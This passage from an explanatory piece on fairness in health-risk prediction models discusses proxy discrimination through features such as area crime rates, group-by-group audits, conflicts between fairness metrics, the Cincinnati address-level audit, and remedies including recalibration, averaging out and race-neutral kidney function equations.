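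Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for a related problem they call unresolved discrimination, in which the group affects a prediction by a route that does not pass through any resolving variable. They reinterpret two scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro as causal diagrams and show that both can produce identical data, although only one contains unresolved discrimination. In general, therefore, no statistical test on the group, the features, the scores and the outcomes can determine whether unresolved discrimination is present.

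To choose between the explanations, a developer needs other evidence, such as whether people's risk changes after they move, or whether illness falls in districts where crime has fallen for reasons unrelated to health. Measuring the suspected cause directly is often easier. In world one, if adding air pollution to the model reduced the crime rate's weight to zero, the developer could use pollution instead.

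### When poverty is missing from the data

Poverty could produce either world. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 people are poor and have a 5% risk, and that nobody else becomes ill. If 60% of people in high-crime areas and 31% of people elsewhere are poor, regardless of group, cases are distributed exactly as in world one. If 77% of group B and 20% of group A are poor, regardless of where they live, cases are distributed exactly as in world two. In both cases, neither the crime rate nor the group has any effect of its own, and adding either to a model that already includes each person's income would not improve its predictions.

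Without income data, the tests would be misleading in both worlds. In world one, the crime rate would appear to measure something about the area when it was only standing in for poverty. In world two, an auditor would correctly conclude that the crime rate predicted illness because it stood in for membership of B, but might wrongly infer that membership itself caused the illness.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why a protected characteristic may predict an outcome. It may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. It may stand in for a cause that nobody can yet measure well. In their example, sex partly predicts car insurance claims because young women drive more carefully than young men. Or it may stand in for something measurable that the developer left out. If income explains the difference between A and B, the discrimination is of this last kind, and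 collecting income data would remove the need for a proxy. Lifetime wealth or hardship in childhood is much harder to record, so adding current income may remove only part of the effect.

### When several features reveal the group together

Checking features one at a time misses combinations that reveal a person's group. Suppose half of group B live in areas with high crime and high rents, and the other half in areas with low crime and low rents. Group A is split equally between areas with high crime and low rents and areas with low crime and high rents. Neither the crime rate nor the rent level alone helps predict a person's group, but together they predict it perfectly.

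An auditor can train a model to predict the protected group from all the inputs together, once with the crime rate and once without it. If the model predicts the group well both times, the other inputs already reveal the group, and removing the crime rate would do little to hide it. Lawyers and computer scientists call this redundant encoding (*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*).

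Even if a combination of features could reveal the group, the health model may not use it. A logistic regression that only adds up its inputs could not use the pattern of crime and rents, but a model built from decision trees could. There is also no unique way to divide responsibility among features that reveal the group only together. Removing either the crime rate or the rents would break the combination, and the test gives no reason to prefer removing one over the other.

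Prince and Schwarcz argue that this kind of reconstruction is inevitable when a forbidden characteristic predicts the outcome in ways that the permitted data can't capture more directly. A powerful model with enough data will find substitutes for the characteristic, including ones that no person would think of. In world two, each additional feature that revealed the group would bring the scores closer to 3.86% for B and 1% for A. The model would become more accurate and, by their definition, discriminate more completely, so accuracy can't show that a model is free of proxy discrimination.

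### What the race column measures

Adding race to a model assumes that race is separate from the features under test, which Gamal (2026) disputes in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*. Officials and judges have historically used ancestry, religion, birthplace and residence to decide a person's race. In the 1920s, the US Supreme Court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was not White and so could not qualify for citizenship as a White person. If such features helped create racial categories, an analyst who tries to remove the effect of race from them treats race as more distinct than it is.

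The objection matters in practice for health prediction. Suppose race predicts an illness because it stands for exposure to racism, such as discrimination in housing, work or medical care. The race column measures that exposure crudely, because everyone in a group has the same entry whatever they have experienced. If housing discrimination has confined some members of group B to high-crime districts, the crime rate may measure their exposure better than the race column does. The crime rate would then keep its weight after the developer added race, so it would appear unrelated to race.

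The same doubt applies to world one. The average risk there is 2.43% for B and 1.77% for A, entirely because more members of B live in high-crime areas. The crime rate predicts equally well in both groups, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy for B. But if discrimination determined where people live, the difference in risk still results from discrimination. The score accurately estimates each person's risk, and whether using it is fair depends on what the programme does with it.

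The developer also cannot settle the question by imagining the same person with a different race. Kilbertus and colleagues note that such an intervention is notoriously hard to define, because race may have influenced a person's schooling, address and treatment since birth. Partly for this reason, they prefer to study changes to more concrete features, such as a name.

### Whether every useful feature is a proxy

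A common objection to banning proxies is that nearly every useful feature correlates with some protected characteristic, so a ban would rule out prediction altogether. Blood pressure, diagnoses and prescriptions all vary with age and often with race and sex. Tschantz agrees that a definition of proxies based on correlation applies to almost any pair of interesting variables, and adds that an auditor with enough ways of measuring correlation could accuse almost any feature of being a proxy. The correlation can also depend on the population. A feature might be unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta.

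One reply is that correlation with a group is not enough to make a feature a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) uses the term "proxy power", which can be zero even for a feature that is highly correlated with sex. Blood pressure predicts strokes among people of the same race, sex and age, so its predictive value does not come only from its correlation with those characteristics. In world two, the crime rate predicts nothing among people of the same group. The objection is therefore strong against the broadest definition but much weaker against the definition based on why a feature predicts.

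Many features will predict a little less well once the protected group is in the model, so Tschantz treats proxy discrimination as a matter of degree. Tschantz doubts that anyone can define a precise category of forbidden features without making it very narrow or prohibiting almost all classification. An auditor can still give priority to features that reveal a lot about the group, lose much of their weight when the group is added to the model, and affect important decisions.

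*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* warns that a model designed to minimise proxies for sex may rely more on proxies for race, so a developer should repeat the tests for every protected group with enough data. The comparison with and without the group is also the basis for a method that averages the group out of the scores.

The errors in world two matter whether or not the crime rate is called a "proxy". A member of A in a high-crime area gets a score three times too high, and a member of B elsewhere gets one less than half as high as it should be. A developer who finds such errors has a reason to look for a better input, even if every alternative also correlates with the group to some extent.

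## Checking the scores group by group

A health-risk classifier can work well on average and badly for one group, even if none of its inputs is a proxy. A group audit checks for this by calculating the same performance measures separately for each group. The auditor needs the scores, the outcomes and each person's group, but doesn't need to see inside the model, so a hospital can audit a product it has bought.

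### The audit step by step

1. Choose the groups before looking at any results. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, use the term "contextualised groups of interest" for people who share characteristics with a known or suspected link to unequal health outcomes in the model's intended use. For a model that uses a crime rate, these would include racial groups, women and men, age bands, and people whose area has no crime data. An auditor who tests 20 groups that don't really differ will find about one apparent difference by chance, so it matters that the list came first.

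2. Add the combinations that could hide a problem. An 80-year-old Black woman may face disadvantages that separate checks on age, race and sex would miss, as Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*.

3. Find out which group each person belongs to, and treat people with no recorded group as a group of their own. Matos and colleagues cite an audit of Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a hospital patient is getting worse. Its AUROC was at least as high in most groups as in the reference group, but among patients of unknown ethnicity it was only 0.93 times as high.

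4. Use the cut-off at which the programme will really act. If staff can call 500 people, that is the score of the 500th person. A gap at one cut-off can vanish at another.

5. For each group, calculate calibration, sensitivity, PPV, net benefit and the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. Give a confidence interval for every figure and for every difference between groups.

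6. Judge each gap by what a flag leads to, and look for its cause.

World one from the earlier invented population, in which risk depends only on the area, shows what such an audit can find. Suppose a programme with a cut-off of 2% flags everyone in high-crime areas. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 2,100 of 3,500 | 900 of 6,500 |
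| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | 1.0 (0.80 to 1.24) | 1.0 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| PPV | 3.0% (2.4% to 3.8%) | 3.0% (2.1% to 4.3%) |
| Sensitivity | 74% (64% to 82%) | 23% (17% to 32%) |
| False positive rate | 60% (58% to 61%) | 14% (13% to 15%) |
| Net benefit per 10,000 members | 61 (17 to 106) | 14 (−2 to 30) |

The predicted number of cases is right in both groups, and a flag means the same 3% risk for everyone flagged. But the programme finds about three-quarters of the cases in B and less than a quarter of those in A. It also flags more than half of the healthy people in B.

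In world two, where risk depends only on the group, the same flags produce almost the same error rates. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are both 60% in B and 14% in A. But the model is now badly calibrated. It predicts 85 cases in B, where there are 135, and 115 in A, where there are 65. PPV also differs between the groups, at 3.9% in B and 1% in A. An auditor who looked only at error rates could not tell that every score is right in world one and wrong in world two.

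Many researchers look only at error rates. In *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) reviewed 272 papers on fairness in medical AI and found that only nine assessed calibration. The most common performance measures compared either sensitivity alone or both sensitivity and the false positive rate across groups.

### Why equal PPV and equal error rates conflict

In computer science, predictive parity means equal PPV between groups, equal opportunity means equal sensitivity, and equalised odds means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. World one has predictive parity but fails the other two by a wide margin.

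Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that an imperfect model can't satisfy predictive parity and equalised odds together when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the outcome. The proof needs only counting. Suppose a group has n members and a base rate of p. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × n of them. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × n people without the outcome gives

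false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV)/PPV × p/(1 − p)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV, the false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. In world one, the base rates are 2.43% in B and 1.77% in A. With a PPV of 3% and a sensitivity of 50% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 40% in B and 29% in A.

A model can have equal PPV and equal sensitivity across groups provided that its false positive rates differ, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes. Calibration in every group conflicts with equalised odds unless the model is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, according to *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024). Neither exception is common in medicine.

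This result became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, in which the tool's defenders and critics both described it correctly. In Chouldechova's data, its scores were roughly calibrated for Black and White defendants and PPV was similar at most cut-offs, but its error rates differed. *Fairness as an afterthought* (Banja, Gichoya and colleagues, 2023) describes how false predictions of reoffending fell more heavily on Black defendants, who spent more time in jail as a result.

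Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, show how a difference in base rates alone can make the same prediction wrong more often for one group than for another. In their invented example, half of 1,000 women on parole reoffend, and a model makes the wrong prediction for 40% of those who do and 40% of those who don't. The men in the example include twice as many reoffenders and the same number of non-reoffenders, and both error rates stay at 40%. A prediction that someone will reoffend is then wrong 40% of the time for women and 25% of the time for men. A prediction that someone will not reoffend is wrong 40% of the time for women and 57% of the time for men.

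A developer shouldn't use the theorem to excuse every gap. In world one, unequal base rates alone would make B's false positive rate about 1.4 times A's, but the actual ratio is 4.4. The rest arises because the model's only information about people is their area, and 60% of B live in the flagged areas compared with 14% of A. A model with good information about individuals could have a much smaller gap.

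### Which gap matters

If the flag in world one leads to an offer of preventive medicine, the 88 members of A who will fall ill but get no offer have the most reason to complain. The programme misses 77% of A's cases and 26% of B's, so sensitivity is the measure to examine first. False positives also have drawbacks, since they use staff time and may worry healthy people, but those people can decline the offer.

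Now suppose an insurer uses the same flag to raise premiums. This harms the people who pay more but never become ill, who make up 60% of the healthy members of B and 14% of the healthy members of A. B did better than A under the first programme but does worse under this one, although the model, cut-off and scores are the same.

PPV matters in both cases because, if it were much lower for one group, the programme would be acting on weaker evidence about that group's flagged members. Staff might also learn to take their flags less seriously.

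A group's error rate can be hard to interpret without knowing the group's underlying risk and how the scores will be used. Matos and colleagues describe an audit of intensive-care models by Yang and colleagues, who linked hospital records to data on patients' communities and predicted deaths and readmissions. At a cut-off of 50%, false positive rates were higher for patients who were older, Black or female, and for those from poorer communities. Some of these groups may also have a higher risk of death, which would raise their false positive rates even if every score were correct. Yang and colleagues chose 50% for demonstration, so the finding does not show who would lose out in a real programme. To work that out, an auditor would need to know what doctors do when the model flags a patient.

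### Scoring every address in Cincinnati

*Precision risk assessment for pediatric hospitalization using address-level data in Cincinnati, Ohio* (Hartlage, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a model that uses crime data. The model gave each of the city's 77,077 residential addresses a score for the risk of child hospitalisation. The outcome was the number of times children from the address were admitted to Cincinnati Children's Hospital between July 2016 and June 2022. The hospital handles about 95% of children's admissions in the county. The researchers matched 81.5% of admissions to an address, leaving 10,085 admissions from 5,704 addresses.

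The model had 30 inputs, all from public sources. Eleven described the home and its immediate surroundings, including its market value, breaches of the housing code, and the number of violent crimes within 200 metres. The other 19 described the census tract. The researchers used a random forest, which builds many decision trees and predicts each address's outcome from those of similar addresses. The trees relied most on housing-code breaches and violent crime. As with SHAP scores, this reliance doesn't show how much worse the model would be without the crime data.

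The AUROC for identifying addresses with at least one admission was 0.98 in the six years of data that the researchers used to build the model, but 0.75 for admissions in the following year. Ranking addresses by their past admissions reached 0.68, so the model improved on this.

Large apartment buildings have more admissions because more children live in them. The researchers therefore built a second model to predict admissions minus births at each address. The two models disagreed about many addresses. Single-family homes made up 30% of the addresses that only the first model rated high-risk and 86% of those that only the second did.

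To audit both models, Hartlage and colleagues sorted addresses into quarters by the share of white residents in the census block, the smallest census area. The models generally performed worse in the quarter with the lowest share than in the quarter with the highest. The largest gap between these quarters was 0.14, in the second model's sensitivity for the 2.4% of addresses with the worst outcomes. If those roughly 1,850 addresses were spread evenly over the quarters, the sampling error in this gap would be at most about seven percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

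Some researchers treat a gap below 0.2 as tolerable, but they borrowed that threshold from US employment law, and a rule for hiring disputes has no bearing on how much a gap matters here. Hartlage and colleagues have good reason to call 0.14 "still concerning". They suggest using the scores to refer families to housing lawyers and to offer screening, so low sensitivity would mean that children in the least white areas miss out on help.

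The cause of the gap is less clear. Only 60.5% of addresses in the least white quarter are single-family homes, compared with 78.1% in the most white quarter, and the researchers suspect that their data describe apartments less well. Subtracting births could also distort the outcome. A building with 20 admissions and 100 births would score −80, far below an empty house's score of 0. Inspectors also respond only to complaints, and tenants who distrust the city may report fewer housing problems.

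The audit used the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, a method that Van Calster and colleagues reject. A hospital with enough staff to visit 500 homes would need to repeat the audit using the score of the 500th-ranked home as the cut-off. It should also check where the unmatched 18.5% of admissions came from. If many came from one part of the city, the audit would understate how many children the model misses there.

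### When nobody recorded race

Hartlage and colleagues compared areas because they had no data on each family's race, and they acknowledge that a particular household may not resemble the rest of its block. Comparing areas can easily understate a gap between groups. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases among White children and 60% among Black children, wherever they live. If Black children account for 70% of cases in one area and 20% in another, the model will find 66% of cases in the first area and 76% in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points between areas when the gap between groups is 20.

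A comparison by area can also overstate the gap between groups. In world one, the programme flags everyone in high-crime areas and nobody elsewhere, so the comparison would give sensitivities of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The true gap between A and B is 51 points. An area audit is still worth doing because it shows which neighbourhoods the programme serves badly, but it can't show how well it serves a racial group.

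Another approach is to infer each person's race from their name and address. A common method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the person's surname, then updates it using the make-up of the neighbourhood. In the invented population, half of the people with a particular surname might belong to B. Members of B are 4.3 times as likely as members of A to live in a high-crime area, so the method gives someone with this surname an 81% chance of belonging to B if they live in a high-crime area and a 32% chance if they live elsewhere. It would label people with this surname as B in high-crime areas and as A elsewhere, so its mistakes fall mostly on members of A in high-crime areas and members of B elsewhere.

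Errors in the inferred group label can make the measured gap smaller or larger than the true one. If the label were wrong for a random fifth of each group in world one, sensitivity would appear to be 61% in B and 31% in A, and the measured gap would shrink from 51 points to 30. If the auditor used only addresses and assigned everyone in high-crime areas to group B, the measured gap would grow to 100 points. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of error dominates can't tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one.

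Alderman and colleagues recommend that people report their own characteristics wherever possible, and that anyone who infers them by computer explain how and why. A health system that can't ask every patient can ask a random sample. The sample would show how often the inferred labels are wrong in each kind of area, and with enough cases it could support a small audit of its own.

### Small groups and different ages

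Even good group data may contain too few cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. Dividing world one's 200 cases by group, sex and three age bands leaves an average of 17 in each of the 12 combinations. If the model flagged 12 of the 17 cases in one combination, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there would run from 47% to 87%. Estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points can take about 100 cases, or 5,000 people in the subgroup if 2% have the outcome.

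*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* encourages researchers to check performance in key groups, especially when samples are large enough. That advice is sound, but it leaves open what to do about small groups, for which the model may perform worst. Merging them into a category such as "other" gives a narrower confidence interval, but for people who may have little in common. Pooling data from several years or hospitals is better, if care was similar across them. When neither is possible, the auditor should report the wide interval and say that the audit could not determine how well the model performs for that group.

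AUROC can also differ between groups simply because their age mixes differ. Suppose a model uses only age, and correctly assigns a risk of 2% to younger adults and 8% to older adults in every group. Its AUROC is 0.66 in a group where half the members are older, but 0.61 in a group where one in ten is older. The predicted risks are equally accurate in both groups, but the second group has a smaller share of pairs with one older and one younger person for the model to rank.

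The auditor can handle this by comparing the groups within age bands, or by giving each person a statistical weight so that both groups have the same age mix. With the same age mix, the AUROC in this example would be 0.66 in both groups.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Three sets of international guidance cover parts of this work. Each came from a long process of surveys and votes among researchers, clinicians, patients and others.

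*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Several of its 27 main items concern groups. Authors should describe known health inequalities, say whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way for every group, and explain how they chose any cut-off. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups, and describe anything they did to make the model fairer. The checklist doesn't say how to build or test a model, and a paper can meet every item even if its model is very unfair.

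*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge whether a study's methods are sound, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Fairness comes up in the questions on participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis rather than in a section of its own. One question is whether the researchers tested the model appropriately, for example by measuring calibration, discrimination and net benefit. The tool also distinguishes bias, a systematic error in the estimated performance, from the imprecision of a small sample. A group audit can have either problem, and collecting more data reduces only the imprecision.

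Alderman and colleagues present STANDING Together's 29 recommendations about data, 18 for the people who compile a dataset and 11 for those who use it. Compilers should describe which groups are present, which are missing and why, and how much information is missing for each. Users should identify in advance the groups at risk of "disparate performance or harm", in the words of HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025). If they can't meet a recommendation, they should say so and explain why.

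Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI sets a largest acceptable gap. Matos and colleagues, several of whom helped to write TRIPOD+AI, say that it and two other guidelines for medical AI, STANDING Together and FUTURE-AI, address fairness "with caution and minimal specificity". Many researchers don't do even what the guidance asks. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* found fairness "almost entirely absent" from research on models for diagnosing appendicitis in children. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies of software that extracts facts from breast cancer reports. Only one study fully described its approach to fairness, and six did not mention the subject. These nine studies are only indirect evidence about risk prediction.

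### Doubts about parity in medicine

Matos and colleagues make the most detailed case against judging medical models by whether groups have equal scores on some measure. They collected 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers and found that only 19 had been designed for health care. They call the widely used equalised odds metric "inadvisable" because it combines two kinds of error in one number, which makes the result hard to interpret. They would accept comparing sensitivity and false positive rates separately, with caution. They recommend comparing AUROCs only alongside calibration, and want a calibration plot for each group.

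World one shows how making sensitivity equal across groups can do harm. To raise A's sensitivity from 23% to B's 74%, the programme would have to flag about 3,700 more members of A, all with a risk of 1.57%. It would find 58 more cases, but because these people are below the 2% cut-off, the false positives would outweigh the gain. Net benefit in A would fall from 14 per 10,000 members to −11, which is worse than having no programme. The programme could instead flag fewer members of B until B's sensitivity fell to 23%, but it would then miss 43 more cases in B without finding any more in A.

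Of the 63 metrics, only the net benefit in each group measures whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. Matos and colleagues recommend it where there is a clear clinical reason for the cut-off, though they want more testing. Auditors should not try to equalise it across groups, because a group with fewer cases has less to gain and will usually have a lower net benefit even from a perfect model. They should instead compare the model with flagging everyone and flagging nobody in the same group. In world one, flagging everyone would score 44 in B and −24 in A, and flagging nobody would score 0 in both, so the crime-rate rule beats both alternatives in each group, though the interval for A includes zero.

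Matos and colleagues favour setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than requiring equal performance. This removes any reason to make a model worse for one group so that it matches another. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and a group that only just reaches it has little protection if the model deteriorates. In a study of surgical patients at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a model that predicted pneumonia became less accurate over ten years. Its accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, widening the existing gap.

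The case for parity is also stronger when the label is biased. Calibration, sensitivity and net benefit are all measured against the recorded outcome, so they can't reveal a biased label such as cost in the care-management algorithm. Comparing how often that algorithm flagged each group doesn't require the cost label, and might have exposed the problem earlier. Equal flag rates are a poor target, though, because even a perfect model would flag a sicker group more often. A better test compares flag rates among people with the same number of illnesses, provided that doctors diagnose those illnesses equally well in each group.

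Banja and colleagues doubt that any one definition of fairness could suit all medical uses. They imagine a hospital that is short of resources in a new pandemic and uses a model that favours well-off patients, because those patients are healthier to begin with and more likely to recover. Some developers want to give poor patients extra weight, some want to treat everyone the same, and some want to put essential workers first. An audit can't settle this disagreement, because the developers could all accept the same figures and still disagree about what is fair.

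They conclude that developers and clinicians must work out together what fairness means for each use, with help from the people the model will affect. This is reasonable, but it lets a developer pick whichever measure makes the model look best. The parties can prevent this by agreeing before the audit which errors matter most and how large a gap between groups they would accept.

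## Keeping, removing or correcting the features

When a test shows that a feature acts as a proxy, or an audit finds a gap between groups, the developer can keep the feature, remove it, replace it with a direct measure of what it stands for, recalibrate the scores for each group, or constrain training so that group membership has less effect. The right choice depends on why the feature predicts the outcome and on what happens to the people flagged.

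### What the options do to the scores

In the invented population of 10,000 adults, risk depends only on the area in world one and only on the group in world two. This table gives the net benefit of five options at a cut-off of 2%, in cases found per 10,000 people:

| Option | World one | World two | Whose group the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the crime rate alone | 31 | 31 | Nobody's |
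| Keep the crime rate and add the group | 31 | 66 | Everyone's, in training and in use |
| Remove the crime rate | 0 | 0 | Nobody's |
| Recalibrate by group | 31 | 66 | Everyone's, in training and in use |
| Average out the group | 31 | 0 | Only people's in the training data |

Without the crime rate, this model has no information, so everyone scores exactly 2%, a risk at which acting brings no net benefit. A real model would have other features, so it would lose less.

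Recalibrating by group means adjusting each group's scores until they match its observed risk. In world two, the crime-only model predicts 85 cases in B, but there are 135, so the developer multiplies B's scores by 135/85. The same step lowers A's scores. Everyone in B is then above the cut-off and everyone in A below it, which is correct, although the scores within each group still vary with a crime rate that has no effect. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (Gou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a real classifier for opioid misuse that missed 32% of cases among Black patients and 17% among White patients, and that needed recalibration to correct the gap.

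Recalibration and adding the group as an input can both give two patients with identical records different scores because they belong to different groups. Many people find this objectionable even when the scores are accurate.

### Averaging out the group

Averaging out means using people's group membership to train the model but not to score them. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed it as an alternative to banning contentious features such as zip codes. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) discuss a version for insurers. Prince and Schwarcz list a legal requirement to use models of this general kind as one possible remedy for proxy discrimination.

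The developer first fits risk on the features and the group together. For each patient, the model then predicts the risk that someone with the same features would have in each group, and averages these predictions using the groups' shares of the whole population:

score(x) = sum over groups d of μ(x, d) × P(d)

Here μ(x, d) is the predicted risk for a person with features x in group d, and P(d) is that group's share of the population. A model that never sees the group in effect calculates a similar sum, but with P(d | x), the group's share among people with the same features. This is how the proxy effect gets in. In world two, B makes up 70% of people in high-crime areas and 35% of the population, so the scores there are

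without the group: 0.70 × 3.86% + 0.30 × 1% = 3%

averaged out: 0.35 × 3.86% + 0.65 × 1% = 2%

The averaged score is 2% in the other areas too, so the crime rate no longer affects it. In world one, both groups have the same risk in the same kind of area, so averaging leaves the scores at 3% and 1.57%. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states that, in general, the two methods agree whenever group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide. In a mixed case, where B's risk is one percentage point higher than A's in the same kind of area, averaging gives 2.65% and 1.72% and keeps the part of the crime rate's effect that is due to the area.

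The drawback is that the predictions no longer reflect B's higher risk. In world two, B has 135 cases, but the averaged scores predict only 70, fewer than the 85 that the crime-only model predicts. An insurer could accept this, since the aim is to stop people in B from paying more because they belong to B. A prevention programme, however, would underestimate the need it exists to meet. Averaging out is therefore much easier to justify for uses that burden people than for uses that support them.

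Lindholm and colleagues warn that such scores typically lose calibration, and even the predicted total number of cases can be wrong. Suppose members of B in high-crime areas have a risk of 5% and everyone else has a risk of 1%. There would be 184 cases, but averaging out would predict 142. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) allows the developer to restore the total by choosing different group shares. Here, the developer would have to treat B as 70% of the population, but this gives exactly the same scores as leaving the group out of the model, and averaging out was meant to change those scores.

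A score without proxy discrimination can also fail the usual group criteria. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which the protected characteristic has no effect on claims once the insurer knows the other features. A price based on those features still fails statistical parity (the same distribution of prices in each group), equalised odds and predictive parity. They object that statistical parity would let one insurer use a feature but forbid another to use it because their customers differ. It would likewise bar a hospital in a segregated city from using a crime rate that a hospital in a mixed city could use, even if risk in both cities depended only on the area.

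*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative that makes prices less sensitive to the protected characteristic. In an example where men are the riskier group, the price for the riskiest customers exceeds even the best estimate for men. That may suit an insurer that wants to penalise risky behaviour, but a patient's neighbourhood is not behaviour, and there is no reason for a health model to exaggerate the risk of living there.

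### Whether removal protects the group

Removing a sensitive attribute can harm the people the removal is meant to protect. If a group is at higher risk, a model without that attribute will underestimate the group's risk, and a supportive programme will offer its members too little help. In world two, this happens to the 1,400 members of B outside high-crime areas. Removing correlated features as well does not reliably solve the problem. *Big Data and Discrimination* simulated loan pricing with real mortgage data and found that restricting an algorithm's inputs can have little effect on price disparities or even widen them.

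The case against keeping the attribute is that the group's recorded risk may result from injustice, for instance if doctors test its members less. Even when the record is accurate, a weight on race can make a difference caused by bad housing or poor care look like a fixed trait of the group. The case for keeping the attribute depends on the recorded difference reflecting real need, while the case against depends on the record being wrong or the difference being remediable, so a developer can't choose between them without examining the label.

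Decision theory adds that a change in scores matters only if it changes what someone does. For a person with true risk r and a cut-off of p, the net benefit of acting is

r − (1 − r) × p/(1 − p) = (r − p)/(1 − p)

This loss is close to zero near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2%, wrongly missing a person whose risk is 2.1% loses about 0.001 of a case, while wrongly missing a member of B whose risk is 3.86% loses nearly 19 times as much. Removing an attribute therefore does little damage if it only moves people a short way across the cut-off, but a lot if it moves many people far.

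Anderson and colleagues applied decision theory to UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infection in young children. They compared the 2018 version with the 2022 version, which replaced race with the duration of the fever and past infections. (A 2020 version kept race but alerted doctors when a positive result depended on it.) In the test data, the gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children fell from 44 percentage points with the 2018 version to 14 with the 2022 version.

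The overall share of children recommended for a catheter sample hardly changed, but the recommendation changed for many individual children. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

The researchers then built a decision tree that follows a child through the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and a possible return visit, and assigns each outcome a utility from 0 to 1. The average expected utility was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. The gap between the groups narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Anderson and colleagues conclude that making predictions fairer does not necessarily make outcomes fairer.

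The principle is sound, but this is a weak test of it. The utilities are based only on bills, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit and $23.67 for the catheter, so they leave out a child's pain and count a missed infection as only the cost of another visit and a course of antibiotics. When the tree included the option of giving antibiotics without a urine test, that option always ranked best, so the researchers removed it.

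The tree also uses the chance of infection predicted by whichever version is being evaluated. If the 2018 version underestimated Black children's risk, the tree would underestimate the harm of missing their infections. By the paper's formula, the gap in utility under that version favoured Black children, presumably because fewer catheters meant smaller bills. The study gives good evidence that removing race changed who gets a catheter, but it cannot show whether the children were better off.

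### Kidney function without race

The best evidence on the effects of removing race from an equation comes from kidney medicine. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The estimate falls as the kidneys fail, and US patients can qualify for the transplant waiting list once it drops to 20. Until 2021, the standard equation raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%, because Black people in the underlying studies had higher creatinine, on average, than others with the same kidney function.

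The adjustment delayed care for some patients. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* reports that, in a cohort of Black patients with kidney disease, estimates without the adjustment would have reached the transplant threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner. Those estimates were also closer to directly measured kidney function, although an earlier study of another group found the opposite.

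The simplest remedy would have been to delete the race adjustment and keep the rest of the kidney function equation. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that this would class 981,038 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, a US task force spent ten months comparing 26 approaches. It chose an equation in which researchers had recalculated all the weights without race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's criteria, which included accuracy, consequences for care and patients' views.

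Refitting moves some of the error to other patients. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) cites a projection that 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis. Williams argues that the old equations were the fair ones, because they led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function. If average creatinine does differ between the groups at the same level of function, any equation that uses creatinine without race must be wrong on average for at least one of them. The task force accepted this error, which its critics consider unacceptable. Measuring kidney function directly would avoid this problem, but it is too laborious for routine use.

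OPTN, the network that runs the US transplant system, has required race-neutral estimates of kidney function since July 2022. Changing the equation did not make up for the years that Black patients had already lost, so in January 2023 OPTN also told hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and restore their waiting time. This remedy had to use race, because only Black patients had lost time through the adjustment.

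Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the 2023 change. More than 21,000 Black candidates regained a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their transplant rate rose immediately by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. HealthDay (2026) describes the study as quasi-experimental, so other events at the time could have contributed, but the timing and the lack of significant change among other patients make the policy a likely cause.

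OPTN (2024) had earlier reported that the share of kidneys going to Black recipients rose by 1.8 percentage points after the switch to race-neutral estimates. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates, but they also fell in every other group, so the decline is not evidence that the new estimates saved lives.

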